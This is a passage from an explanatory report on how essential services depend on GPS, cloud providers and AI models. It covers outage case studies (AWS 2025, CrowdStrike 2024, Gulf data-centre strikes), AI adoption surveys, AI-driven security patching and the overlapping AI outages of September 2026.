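| Phone networks | $81–686 billion | $9.8 billion | Backup clocks, mostly for a day or two |
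| Electricity | $15.7 billion | $0.3 billion | Older monitoring system |
| Finance | Negligible | Negligible | Atomic clocks on site |

Sailors gained little from GPS by this measure because they already had good alternatives, including Loran. The government then closed Loran, and maritime industries now account for a third of the estimated loss. Finance also gained little, but it kept its alternatives and would lose little without GPS. The past benefits of GPS therefore don't show that maritime industries depend on it more than finance does.

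The phone networks' losses would grow as the backup clocks drifted, from an average of $37 million on the first day to $222 million on the fourth and $431 million on the thirtieth. These estimates combine the opinions of only seven experts. One thought wireless service would fail completely after about two weeks, while several expected some calls and texts to still work after a month. The total also leaves out some of the losses that a failure in one industry would cause in another. For example, the estimate for delivery fleets doesn't include the cost of losing the phone networks that connect drivers with dispatchers.

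The latest available UK government estimate seems to be from 2021, when Flytkjær and Sabri put the cost to Britain of losing all satellite navigation at £1.4 billion over 24 hours or £7.6 billion over a week. They allow for existing holdover, so finance loses nothing, but they expect paper maps and similar substitutes to help only a little because the disruption would be so sudden. Automatic cranes at ports would stop, with no alternative. Britain has a much smaller economy than America but a similar estimated daily loss, partly because the British study includes the emergency services, which account for almost half of the week's loss.

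By one estimate, tracking emergency vehicles and staff by satellite is worth £110 million a year to Britain, but losing it for one week would cost almost £2 billion. The figures differ so much because the annual benefit is measured against a Britain that had never adopted satellite navigation and had organised its ambulances in some other way, while the weekly loss would fall on ambulance services that are now organised around it.

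Better backups reduce the estimated loss. Between the 2017 and 2021 versions of the British study, growth in use added £1.17 billion to the estimate, and improvements in holdover and resilience removed almost exactly the same amount. Slides by Proctor, of the agency Innovate UK, suggest that complementary technologies could have cut the 2017 estimate of £5.2 billion for a five-day outage by £1.2 billion to £4.2 billion.

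### Jamming, spoofing and the search for a backup

Most real disruptions are smaller than the ones in these studies, and many are deliberate. Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals with radio noise. Spoofing imitates the signals, so a receiver reports the wrong place or time. Financial firms told RTI that they worried more about false signals than about a loss of signal they could detect.

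In January 2025 Poland recorded 2,732 cases of jamming or spoofing and Lithuania recorded 1,185, according to figures EU governments sent to Brussels when they asked for a joint response. In May the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah, and maritime analysts suspected interference with its GPS. On 1 September the European Commission said jamming had affected a plane carrying its president, Ursula von der Leyen, to Bulgaria the day before. The tracking service Flightradar24 disputed this because the plane had reported good GPS signal quality throughout the flight. RNTF's *RFI* (2026) reports that the problem was still serious enough in November 2026 for the British government to ask industry about systems that could supply time and position when satellite signals are degraded.

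The main US policy is Executive Order 13905, which President Trump signed in February 2020. It told agencies to encourage "responsible use" of positioning and timing services, meaning that users should plan so that a disruption does little damage to essential functions. NIST followed with guidance in 2021, which is voluntary for private companies. Congress had gone further in 2018, when it told the Department of Transportation to set up a land-based backup for GPS timing within two years if Congress provided the money, but no backup was in place by that deadline.

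Companies can buy better holdover clocks, but they may not buy enough of them. London Economics' *Resilient Time Dissemination* found signs of a market failure, in which the direct benefit to a buyer of resilient timing does not reflect the wider economic harm it would prevent. For example, a phone company pays for the clock in each mast, but its customers bear much of the harm when the network fails.

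Britain is planning a public backup to GPS, eLoran, which sends time and position from powerful transmitters on the ground. O’Connor and colleagues put its timing accuracy at 10 to 50 billionths of a second, compared with 10 for GPS, and its position accuracy at 8 to 20 metres. The 2016 fault did not affect eLoran, according to slides by the timing company Chronos Technology (2016). The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology (2025) expected to invite bids in May 2026 for a national network, with a contract running from April 2027 to the end of 2030. A separate military version should be deployable by April 2028, according to the government's announcement, *UK Armed Forces better protected with new jamming proof navigation tech* (2026).

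Elsewhere, eLoran is at an earlier stage. RNTF's *eLoran proposal in Canada, research in Europe* (2026) describes a proposed Canadian system. The US Space Force has instead hired the satellite company OneWeb to provide positioning and timing, according to RNTF's *Space Force OneWeb Contract Adds GPS Backup* (2026). This adds a second source, but it is also in space. The United States still has no national ground-based replacement for Loran-C, sixteen years after closing it.

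### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI models can become hidden inputs, much as GPS receivers did. A hospital might buy scheduling software without knowing that it sends requests to a model, or which company runs that model. Organisations can also lose their backups for AI through decisions that look sensible at the time, such as scrapping an older program to save money or letting staff forget how to do the work. They may also redesign a service around what the model can do, as phone networks did with GPS, until the old method would no longer be adequate even if someone had kept it.

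The comparison is weaker for detecting faults. GPS is one public signal with a published specification, and anyone with a good enough clock can measure its timing error against a known standard. A bank has no equivalent reference for a fraud score. If an update makes the model slightly worse at spotting stolen cards, the bank may only find out weeks later, when customers dispute the payments. Receivers could reject the faulty correction in 2016 because it had the wrong date, but nothing in a fraud score shows that it is wrong.

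AI users can choose between suppliers, which GPS users could not do for many years. However, a private AI provider can change or withdraw its model or raise the price, and a rival's model will not give the same answers. A receiver built for both GPS and Europe's Galileo can switch between them automatically, but a bank would have to test a new fraud-detection model before using it on customers' payments.

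## Cloud services: how one provider's fault reaches thousands of organisations

Cloud services are a closer comparison for AI models than GPS is, because private companies sell them and switching suppliers takes a lot of work. Many AI models also run on cloud services.

The biggest cloud company, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides its data centres into regions, such as Northern Virginia and Bahrain. Each region has several availability zones, groups of buildings far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should leave the others running. On 20 October 2025 a software fault disrupted services across the whole Northern Virginia region. The outage affected more than 1,000 companies, and users worldwide sent over 6.5 million reports to the tracking site Downdetector, according to MPA's *Lloyds, Halifax, HMRC all hit by massive Amazon problem*.

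### How an address record became empty

The fault began with DynamoDB, a database that customers rent and that many of AWS's own services also use. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines that can respond. DynamoDB runs on so many machines that software has to keep their addresses current.

The company's own account, AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia*, describes two kinds of program that do this. The Planner regularly writes a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. The Enactor copies the latest plan into the address book. AWS runs three Enactors in three different zones, so that the work continues if one breaks down. On the night of the fault, they clashed:

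1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays while applying it.
2. The Planner kept writing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was out of date by then.
4. The second Enactor finished its work and deleted any plans much older than its own. One of these was the plan that the slow Enactor had just put into use.

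This left the address record empty, and no Enactor could apply another plan until engineers intervened. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. Having three Enactors protected AWS against the loss of one, but this fault came from two that were both working.

### Why recovery took another twelve hours

The record became empty at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, or 7:48 am the next day in London. Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption continued for almost another 12 hours.

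Much of the delay came from EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management software checks in with each physical machine every few minutes to renew a "lease" on it, and these checks need DynamoDB. Servers that customers were already running kept working, but once a machine's lease expired, EC2 couldn't start new servers on it. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew all the expired leases at once. There were so many that attempts timed out, and the software queued more. AWS had no set procedure for this, but engineers eventually cleared the queues by limiting the incoming work and restarting some of the management machines.

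New servers could now start, but many had no working network connection because another system had a backlog of settings to send out. This disrupted the load balancers, which share traffic among servers and remove any that fail a health check. The new servers alternately failed and passed these checks, so the balancers kept removing healthy equipment. Engineers had to switch off part of this automatic protection to bring it back. Some customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, waited until the following day for service to return, more than 28 hours after the fault began.

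Customers also couldn't open support cases for almost three hours. The support site had moved to another region as planned, and AWS had designed it to bypass an account system if that system didn't respond. Instead, the account system sent invalid responses, which locked out legitimate users. A fallback for an AI model could have the same weakness if it starts only when the model stops answering.

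### What stopped in Britain

*What does the AWS outage mean for Making Tax Digital?* (Scott, 2025) reports that from about 9:30 am, people who tried to log in to the Government Gateway to file a tax return or check their tax got an error message. A minister's written answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Amazon Web Services* (2025), lists four affected organisations: the tax authority HMRC, the Home Office, the driver licensing agency DVLA, and the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. It doesn't specify which of their services stopped. Customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble with online banking, and MPA reports failures at National Rail and in a London Stock Exchange Group data feed.

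The outage probably caused more inconvenience than serious harm, because most people can wait a day to check their tax. A benefits payment that failed on the day a family needed it would be worse. Nine days after the outage, the government still had no estimate of its cost.

### CrowdStrike: a shared fault on customers' own machines

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that organisations install on their own computers to detect attacks. In July 2024 it sent out a defective update that crashed Windows machines. CrowdStrike's *To Our Customers and Partners* (2024) confirms that Mac and Linux machines were unaffected and that the cause was not a cyberattack.

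Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was large because many of those machines belonged to organisations that run critical services.

Using a second cloud provider would not have helped in the CrowdStrike outage, because a company with Windows servers in two clouds would normally run the same security software in both. Using more than one operating system would have been a better precaution. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) found that software and IT companies, which mostly run Linux on their cloud servers, were among the least affected. Repairs were also harder than in the AWS case, where restoring one set of addresses reconnected everyone to the database, whereas many of the crashed Windows machines had to be repaired individually.

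Parametrix, an insurance firm that monitors technology services, estimated the direct loss to the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue), excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. It judged that the update had disrupted 124 of the other 499 companies, including all six airlines, and used its own financial model to estimate their losses. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* explains that direct loss here means lost revenue plus extra expenses. Healthcare lost $1.94 billion, finance $1.15 billion and air travel $0.86 billion. The average loss was about $44 million per affected company, and Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) gives a range from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines.

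The $5.4 billion estimate covers only part of the world's losses. It leaves out smaller companies, public bodies, most foreign firms and the knock-on losses of anyone who relied on an affected company. Parametrix's model is also private, and the company sells insurance against this kind of outage, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

Parametrix expected insurers to cover only 10% to 20% of the loss, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. Fortune (2024) reports similar forecasts of the insured loss from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter ($300 million to $1 billion) and the analytics firm CyberCube ($400 million to $1.5 billion).

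### The strikes on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, early in the US-Israeli war on Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another landed near an AWS data centre in Bahrain. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), AWS told customers that the strikes had damaged buildings and cut off power, and that firefighting had in some cases caused water damage. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the damage disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery. It also reports that the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude model, but that the military didn't disclose whether the strikes had affected its operations.

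Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month, and Amazon repeated its advice to customers to move their work elsewhere (Nation Thailand, *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*). Customers who didn't move in time may have lost data as well as access. In September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Bahrain region, with damage in several zones, was effectively offline.

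Spreading data across zones protects it well against accidents, which usually affect one site at a time, but an enemy can choose to hit several. A copy in another country would have survived, although data laws can make it hard for banks and public bodies to keep one there.

No single precaution would have covered all three incidents:

| Precaution | AWS fault, 2025 | CrowdStrike update, 2024 | Gulf strikes, 2026 |
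|---|---|---|---|
| Second zone in the same region | No help | No help | Probably helped in the UAE, less likely in Bahrain |
| Second region of the same cloud | Helped, apart from some sign-in faults | No help | Helped |
| Second cloud company | Helped, if suppliers had one too | No help | Helped, if its data centres were elsewhere |
| Second operating system | No help | Helped | No help |

### Why customers stay exposed

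An organisation may not know that it relies on a particular cloud, because one of its suppliers holds the contract. Universities found this out in October 2025, when the AWS fault took down Canvas, a website where students get their course materials. Ohio State University told its 70,000 students to ask their instructors about other arrangements, according to Salina Post (2025). The British government's inquiry found that the outage had affected suppliers as well as departments, PublicTechnology reports.

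Customers who know which region they use may still depend on another one. For about an hour and a half, some AWS customers couldn't sign in to the control panel for regions outside Northern Virginia. Over roughly the same period, Redshift customers in every region who used a certain type of login couldn't run queries, because a defect made Redshift look up their user groups in Northern Virginia. After the outage, a member of the House of Lords asked whether British sites had known that their data was in America (Parallel Parliament, 2025), but even a company that kept all its data in London could have been unable to use it that morning.

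Using a second cloud alongside the first would remove this kind of dependence, but it is expensive. The customer has to pay for spare capacity, keep two copies of its data synchronised and train staff on both systems. It may also have to give up products such as DynamoDB that only one company sells. Switching to another cloud would not be enough, because that cloud will have faults too. The week after the AWS failure, a Microsoft outage affected Heathrow Airport and the bank NatWest, among others.

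Suppose a standby in a second cloud would cost a bank £3 million a year. Once every five years, it would prevent an outage that would cost the bank £5 million and its customers £20 million. The standby would save the bank an average of £1 million a year, so the bank has no commercial reason to buy it. But it would save the bank and its customers together an average of £5 million a year, which is more than it costs. London Economics found signs of the same market failure in backup clocks.

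Cloud contracts typically give customers credit against their bills when a service falls short of its promised availability, but don't cover lost business. If a pharmacy pays $2,000 a month for a database and loses $50,000 in sales when it fails, even a full month's credit would cover only 4% of the loss. In the Lords debate, Earl Russell said that Amazon's share price had not moved, and asked whether the government and consumers were bearing the cost. The minister, Lord Leong, replied that businesses have to take responsibility for their own preparations.

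### Fewer failures, but shared ones

Many organisations moved to the cloud from their own servers, which may well have failed more often. AWS can afford to run three Enactors in three zones, while a small hospital might have one server room and two technicians. A big provider can also correct a fault for all its customers at once. After the October failure, AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix the problem.

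The evidence that large clouds are more reliable than organisations' own servers is limited. Parametrix reports that companies with cloud-based systems recovered faster from the CrowdStrike update than those with many physical computers, but recovery from one unusual fault is weak evidence of how often clouds fail. A proper comparison would need outage records from the server rooms they replaced, and few organisations published any.

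Even if clouds fail less often, a country may be worse off relying on one. Suppose 100 hospitals run their own computers, and each loses them on two random days a year. If they all move to a single cloud that fails on one day a year, each hospital has half as much downtime, but all 100 lose their computers on the same day.

But when one hospital's computers fail, other hospitals can take in its patients. Suppose this works as long as no more than five hospitals are down at once. With separate computers, six or more would fail on the same day only about once in 130 years. With the shared cloud, all 100 fail together every year, and none of them can take in the others' patients.

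If a lost hospital-day does ten times as much harm when no other hospital can help, failures of the separate systems cause about 200 units of harm a year and cloud failures cause 1,000. To cause no more harm than the separate systems, the cloud could fail on only one day every five years, so it would have to be ten times as reliable as the computers it replaced instead of twice as reliable.

This example exaggerates the difference in two ways. Separately owned systems don't fail independently if they share a component, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. A cloud failure also rarely stops every customer completely. During the October 2025 outage, existing servers in Northern Virginia kept running, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies.

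Real countries also use more than one cloud. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS had 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group data in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Anthropic, with 2%, and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, with 3%, entered Synergy's top ten for the first time. A year earlier, the three largest companies had 29%, 20% and 13% (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025). Their combined share therefore barely changed, from 62% to 61%, while the market grew by more than half, to $168 billion a quarter.

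Shares of spending are only a rough guide to how many people a failure would reach. Canvas presumably accounts for a tiny part of AWS's revenue, yet the company behind it says that half of the college and university students in North America use it.

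## How far essential services rely on AI models today

Surveys can show how many organisations use AI and sometimes what they use it for. They rarely show what would happen to a service if the AI stopped working, so there is far more evidence about use than about dependence. The evidence is also much better for some sectors than others.

### What the adoption figures measure

The US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% did. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18% (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). By early October 2026 it had reached 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

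Large businesses are more likely to use AI than small ones. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged the Bureau's latest six surveys and found that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. The Bureau's examples of AI include machine learning, voice recognition and virtual agents, so a business that answered "yes" could be using a chatbot or a much older kind of program. Because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI since 19 October, which may make later answers harder to compare with earlier ones.

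Polls of workers give higher figures. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports a Gallup poll from the third quarter of 2026 in which 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. Frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing than before. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) cites a separate study in which 28% used AI at least weekly.

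Many firms can adopt AI and still use it little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

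In the Census Bureau survey that ended in February 2026, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. Most of those businesses didn't use AI, but even if all of the 4.3% that reported a change were AI users, roughly three quarters of AI users had seen no change. This is weak evidence that many firms still have people who could take over the work AI does. A firm can keep the same number of staff but move them to other work, or take on more customers than they could serve without AI.

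Adoption figures can miss dependence, because a business that truthfully reports using no AI may still rely on its bank's fraud model or a supplier's route planner.

### Finance

The most detailed sector survey is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI, up from 75% in 2024, although the regulators warn that the mix of firms has changed.

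Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, accounted for 56% of the AI systems that firms reported. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that foundation models, a similar category that includes large language models, made up only 17% of uses.

The 105 firms that completed the full survey also answered questions about AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Eighty per cent had deployed some, but with different amounts of freedom:

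| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act alone, except where a person has to approve | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little live supervision | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. The most common agents help with office work or coding, and only 16% of firms used agents for automated customer messages. No more than 9% expected to use them within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI make trading decisions by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times.

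From these figures, most agents in British finance seem to advise people or do limited tasks, but older machine learning can have a more direct role. A fraud model scores card payments in milliseconds, so a person has no time to review each one. A bank could therefore depend more on a ten-year-old type of model than on the language models its staff use all day.

Firms increasingly buy their most important AI systems from outside. Third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of such relationships that firms reported. 凤凰网 reports that only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances about security.

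Almost all the firms had a company-wide AI policy, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems. The others might be slow to notice if a model got worse. None of these results shows how many firms could keep an important service going without its model, since a "highly material" system could have an excellent fallback or none.

Regulators now treat shared suppliers as a concern for the whole financial system. The Bank of England warns in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, that advances in AI are making cyber and operational risks more prominent and connecting firms more closely through common technologies and providers.

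### Electricity and water

Electricity and water companies use information technology for tasks like email and billing, and operational technology to monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. Losing an AI model could stop the water supply if the model controlled pumps, but would be a nuisance if it only drafted customer emails.

Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) looked for both in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, the CSET workshop report. They found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology. Some operators used older AI, for instance to better understand the state of their equipment, but this use was still fairly limited, partly because operators feared errors in critical controls. Their sources described no current use of AI in either kind of system in the water sector, though the government material was dated. Many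 of the uses they read about existed only in laboratories or small trials.

The Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, from early 2024, also judged that AI was not widely used in water, power or pipelines. Its examples of AI uses for the grid include predicting wind and sunshine, matching demand to supply and spotting equipment that needs maintenance. In 2019 Google used a model to predict the output of its wind farms 36 hours ahead, which raised their revenue per megawatt-hour by about 20%.

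Grid planners use a forecast like this as advice, and the turbines can run without it. If planners lost the model, they would go back to less accurate forecasts and probably keep more spare power stations ready, which would cost money but wouldn't cause a blackout by itself.

Both reports are old by the standards of AI. The companies that Crichton and colleagues studied were already considering AI for real-time control of energy equipment, with a person overseeing it, and some may have started since. But utilities often keep control equipment for decades and have good reason to be cautious about changing it. Many pumps and substations quite likely still run with little or no AI, although nobody has published a count.

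### Health care

In early October 2026, 27.6% of US health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly more than the 24.6% of all businesses, according to Kent Applied. Eleven months earlier the figure was 18.1%. The category includes dentists and nurseries as well as hospitals, and a two-person clinic counts as much as a large hospital, so these figures aren't a good guide to AI use in emergency care.

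Clinics use language models mainly for paperwork, such as drafting notes from a recorded appointment. Older image-recognition models mark suspicious areas on scans for a radiologist to check. In both cases the AI normally advises, and a clinician can work without it, though perhaps more slowly. Suppose a clinic used to see 20 patients a day and now books 24 because its doctors no longer write their own notes. If the tool fails one morning, the clinic will have to run late or send four patients home.

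A failure would have worse consequences if the model decided which emergency calls to answer first, or had replaced the night-shift radiologist, than if it only took notes. The adoption figures don't distinguish between these uses.

### Government and defence

US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, which makes government more open than most industries. Crichton and colleagues consulted the inventories of the Treasury, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency, but these covered only work inside the agencies, not the banks, grids and water companies they oversee. An inventory of uses also doesn't show which benefits payments or border checks would stop without a model.

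Defence is harder to assess because so much of it is secret. The public knows that the US military has used Claude, a language model, but not whether any operation would stop without it. A model that summarises reports has only an advisory role, and a command could manage without it if it still had enough analysts to read them all. Outsiders can't tell whether commands still have that many analysts.

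### Software development

Software developers use language models for advice and as coding agents, which can edit a program, run its tests and try again if they fail, usually before a person approves the result. In the British finance survey, coding agents were among the most widely deployed types, and operations and IT accounted for about 31% of all AI systems.

AI may have changed staffing more in the information sector, which includes software publishers, than in other sectors. It was the only sector in which fewer than 92% of US businesses told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their employment.

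Finished software runs without the coding agent that wrote it. If every coding agent stopped tonight, payments and hospital records would still work tomorrow, though companies would release new features later than planned. But losing the agents during another outage could prolong it, because engineers who have relied on them may take longer to repair code that they did not write and have never read closely.

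### Security repair

Repairing security flaws may be the strongest example of growing dependence on AI. When someone finds a flaw that an attacker could use, the software's maker writes a patch, a change to the program that fixes it. Every organisation that runs the software must then test and install the patch. Once the patch is released, attackers can study what it changed and use the flaw against anyone who hasn't installed it.

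AI has greatly accelerated the first step. Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The security firm Qualys counted more than 1,200 in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

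Testing and installing patches still take a lot of human work. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. This shows that people can still do the repairs, at least at a company that can afford 4,000 of them, but a small water company or a rural hospital can't afford that many.

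Suppose a hospital group's engineers can test and install 50 patches a week without AI. AI tools used elsewhere raise the number of new patches to 400 a week, so the group buys its own AI tool, which lets it install 420. If it loses the tool for two weeks, it falls 700 patches behind. Once the tool is back, the group can reduce the backlog by only 20 patches a week, so catching up takes another 35 weeks. Patients would notice nothing on the first day, but the group would be easier to attack for most of a year.

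The engineers could reduce the danger by installing the most urgent patches first. Attackers were known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4%, of the 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026 by mid-November, according to Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck. At that rate, only five or six of the hospital group's 400 weekly patches would close a flaw that attackers use, and its engineers could easily install those by hand. But the engineers can't be sure in advance which patches those are. Attackers may also have used more flaws than are known, and better AI could help them use a larger share.

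Defenders' dependence on AI is unusual because they need it partly to keep up with attackers who use it too. If attackers lost their models at the same time, defenders could manage with slower repairs. But when a provider's service fails, a hospital that rents its model from that provider loses access, while an attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can run on their own machines) can keep using it.

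The need may also be temporary. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that he expects the discovery of flaws to peak and then slow as companies fix the underlying problems in their software. That is plausible for old programs that change little, but less convincing for software that companies keep rewriting, since new code can bring new flaws.

### The outages of 12 to 17 November 2026

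In mid-November 2026, several large American systems failed within a week. Stanciuc describes a Microsoft 365 failure that disrupted email for millions of people, a nationwide halt to flights by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and problems Chase customers had accessing their money. The National Security Agency's (NSA) classified network and Apple's payment and storage services also failed. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) also reports a system failure at United Airlines that delayed and cancelled flights. Forlini reports outages at Bank of America and Wells Fargo.

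None of the organisations called its outage an attack, and most blamed system upgrades that went wrong, according to the Wall Street Journal. The disruption at JPMorgan Chase on Monday 16 November also affected other banks. Two people told Reuters that regulators contacted lenders to check that they had contained the problem and that it was not a cyberattack (*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, Reuters via BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

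On 18 November a more specific explanation became widely known. Three anonymous people told the Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately given members of Congress the same account. Both had reportedly said that AI models found many flaws in their systems, and that the fixes they rushed to install temporarily overwhelmed those systems. A spokesperson for Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also told Forlini that badly installed patches were linked to the NSA and bank outages.

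Members of the administration gave vaguer explanations. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' patching was at times "creating short-term disruption". Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin blamed new technology on top of very old computers and said he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that nothing so far indicated the outages were related.

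Rushed patching is a plausible explanation for the outages. Yuval Itzchakov, who runs technology at the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else relies on. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 showed how much damage one faulty security update can do. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, also blamed "a deluge of patches" for some of the outages. Both executives know the field well, but they also sell products to companies worried about such failures, and neither has published evidence from inside the affected systems.

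Crosscheck's fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) found that the official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted the anonymous account. Crosscheck rated the claim about what Congress had heard as misleading. It also judged two broader claims unproven: that AI-accelerated patching had caused the wave of outages, and that officials had been more candid in private than in public.

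Proving this explanation for any one outage would require showing three things: that AI found the flaw, that the organisation hurried the patch as a result, and that this patch broke the system. A failed "upgrade" might have been a security patch, a new feature or a planned replacement of old equipment. AWS published a step-by-step account of its 2025 failure that settles such questions. Without similar accounts from the banks, the FAA and the NSA, the evidence shows at most that rushed patches probably contributed to some of the outages.

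The systems that failed in these outages were for email, payments, flights and secure messages. Even if the anonymous sources are entirely right, AI only increased the number of changes that engineers had to make to those systems. Nobody has reported that a bank or an airline stopped because it couldn't reach a model, so counting these outages as failures of AI dependence would exaggerate how far essential services already need AI to run. The outages do show how a bank could come under pressure to buy AI for testing patches, and then find that it can't keep up without it.

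### What nobody can look up

No public register shows which essential services would stop without an AI model. The Census Bureau counts businesses that use AI, the Bank of England publishes percentages without naming firms, and federal inventories list AI uses but not fallbacks. Crichton and colleagues could not establish how many of the thousands of organisations in finance, energy and water used AI, or what they used it for.

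Some organisations may not know how far their own essential services rely on AI models. Shelby argues that in financial firms, one team usually checks whether a model is accurate and fair, while another plans for the failure of important services, and that the two rarely share a list. The first team may therefore approve a model without anyone recording which service depends on it, how long the service could go without it, or what would replace it.

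A useful entry in a register of AI dependence might read: "Ambulance dispatch, one rented model, tolerable outage four hours, paper maps and six trained staff as fallback, last tested in March." An organisation that had already done the test could write this in an afternoon. Requiring organisations to map their dependence would produce such entries, though regulators might need to keep them confidential, because a public list of services with no fallback would help attackers.

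## How AI services fail

An AI service can fail its users in three ways. In an outage, the model stops answering or returns errors. In silent degradation, it keeps answering, but the answers get worse without triggering an alert. In a withdrawal, the model still works, but a user organisation (a company or public body that uses AI to deliver its own services) loses access to it. Outages are the easiest to study because everyone notices them.

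### The outages of 3 September 2026

On Thursday 3 September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed within a few hours. (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is part of SpaceX.) Outages of a single service are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once.

The times below are in UTC. They come from the companies' status pages and statements, as recorded in Notebookcheck, CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), and two Pulsetic pages of copied status updates, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

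| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:37–12:56 | One Claude model, Sonnet 5, returns errors |
| 13:26 | Anthropic starts investigating errors on several other Claude models |
| 13:30 | Grok's outage begins |
| 14:43 | A routing error begins to block some users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent |
| 14:58 | OpenAI's status page lists the problem |
| 15:17 | OpenAI fixes the routing error |
| 16:16 | Claude's outage ends |
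| 16:55 | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved, after a second spell of errors |
| 17:07 | Grok's outage ends |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculates that all three services were affected together for 93 minutes, counting from the start of OpenAI's routing error to Claude's recovery. Many ChatGPT users probably regained access sooner, since OpenAI fixed the error after 34 minutes. OpenAI's status page took 15 minutes to list the problem, so an organisation that waits for an official notice before starting its fallback would lose that time.

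The failures spread to products built on the models. Schoon reports in *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down* that the coding tool Cursor confirmed an outage that resulted from those at Claude and Grok. Duke University's IT department declared the OpenAI problem resolved at 18:33 UTC, more than an hour and a half after OpenAI did (Duke OIT, *AI*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions an essential service that stopped.

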